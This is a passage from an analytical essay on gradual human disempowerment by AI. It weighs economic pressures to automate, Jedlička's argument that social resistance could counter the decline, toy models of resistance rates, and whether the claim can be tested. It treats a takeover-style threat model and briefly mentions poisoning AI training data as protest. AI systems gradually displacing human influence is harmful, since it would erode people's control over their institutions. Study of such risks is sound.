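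People who notice may also be unable to stop, like the two firms that both automated their purchasing. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who doesn't want to dismiss the staff but must either automate or close once a competitor automates. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly expects people to hand over power voluntarily in a vicious cycle, even if developers align AI with its users. Rodrik thinks restraint will require commitment because the immediate benefits of AI are so tempting.

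In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the writer Gregory Stock says that precautions such as slowing AI development will "obviously never happen". He is right that the letter calling for a six-month pause failed, but one failure is poor evidence that such precautions will never happen. Societies have restricted profitable products before, including asbestos and leaded petrol, after long delays. In both cases, though, researchers could measure the harm, which helped campaigners win the argument.

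Mitchell points out in the CBS News article that measurement is not enough without action. She recommends "strategic friction", which means deliberately keeping people involved at certain steps of a task. A company can start doing this before anyone has agreed on how to measure influence. But without some measurement, nobody will know whether the people at those steps are deciding anything.

### Would resistance stop the decline?

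In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies react. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He says both describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could counter a decline in human influence. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become more determined to restore it, a response psychologists call reactance. Movements can turn such feelings into strikes, votes and sabotage. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of the same response to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood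 writers' strike of 2023. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

The reaction could even come before AI has transformed the world. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect that transformation. If enough people act on that expectation, they could prevent the predicted disempowerment. This is an important challenge to the measurement problem, because people who act on a forecast don't need to wait for an indicator to fall.

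The criticism is right about the missing mechanisms, and adding resistance to the earlier model greatly reduces the loss. Suppose people win back 15% of the accumulated loss in each system every year. The loss then reaches about 13 points after 20 years, compared with 57 without resistance, and never rises above 20. But if people perceive only half of the loss and resist in proportion, they win back 7.5% a year, which is less than the 10% that the two systems add to each other's losses. The loss then reaches about 26 points after 20 years and keeps growing. With these invented numbers, people have to perceive more than two thirds of the loss for it to level off.

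In the drift example, people who compared the present with the previous five years would perceive about 27% of the loss in year 10 and less than 10% in year 23. Resistance based on such comparisons would therefore weaken as the loss grew. People might instead react strongly to something visible, such as a wave of redundancies or a new data centre. Their reaction could slow the decline, or it could lead to a compromise on that issue while human influence kept falling elsewhere.

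Resistance also depends on leverage. The writers' strike won limits on studios' use of AI partly because the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why societies serve people, strikes will become less effective as AI takes over more work, so the successes of the 2020s may be weak evidence that resistance will work in the 2040s. The Luddites are not an encouraging example either, since Jedlička himself says such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect.

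He also concedes that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning, and that an uprising might fail and strengthen the existing order. His argument therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that opposition would come in time or succeed.

He expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. If he is right, measurement will be easier, because researchers will be able to compare countries for longer than if the change were uniform and global.

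### Can anyone test the claim?

If nobody can measure how well a society serves its people, a decline is also hard to confirm. Critics can fairly worry that any result would count as support for the claim that people are losing influence unnoticed. Wages would support it whether they fell or rose, because prosperity can hide a loss of influence. Protest would be taken as a sign that people were losing power, and its absence as a sign that they had adapted.

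If our indicators show no decline in human influence, that is evidence against a decline, but only weak evidence if they miss most declines. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that human influence is falling substantially. If it isn't falling, the indicators show no decline 95% of the time. If it is, they still show no decline 80% of the time. Seeing no decline should then lower our estimate from 30% to about 27%. Better indicators, which missed only 30% of real declines, would lower it to about 12%.

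Poor statistics that show no sign of a decline in human influence are weak evidence against one. They should not be counted as evidence *for* a decline unless someone can explain why they would look more reassuring during a decline than without one. The uncertainty is also no reason to start with a high estimate of the chance of a decline. Someone who started at 5% should end up at about 4% after seeing these statistics.

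RAND says that the erosion of human agency is measurable but acknowledges that there are no widely accepted metrics for it. These claims are compatible because researchers may be able to count the people who must agree to a committee's decisions, but not the people whose agreement a culture depends on. They can also test parts of the argument without measuring the erosion as a whole.

The theory that governments serve people less well when they need people less can be tested. Suppose that in 2040 some governments get most of their revenue from AI companies and use AI for most of their administration. If their policies still followed public opinion as closely as those of other governments, and people who challenged a decision still succeeded as often, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Its supporters would have to say now how long they would wait for the effect to appear. Otherwise,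 they could always reply that the decline had not started yet.

The claim that the loss would be irreversible is harder to test safely. Researchers can check whether a benefits office could return to human decisions, but they can't let a whole society lose its influence to see whether it could regain it. If the claim is true, direct confirmation would come too late to be useful. Governments often take precautions against disasters they can't test at full scale, such as a meltdown at a particular reactor, by testing the components and estimating how they would fail together. Researchers have tested only a few of a society's components so far, and they are still guessing how strongly one system's losses affect another, a figure that matters a great deal in the earlier model.
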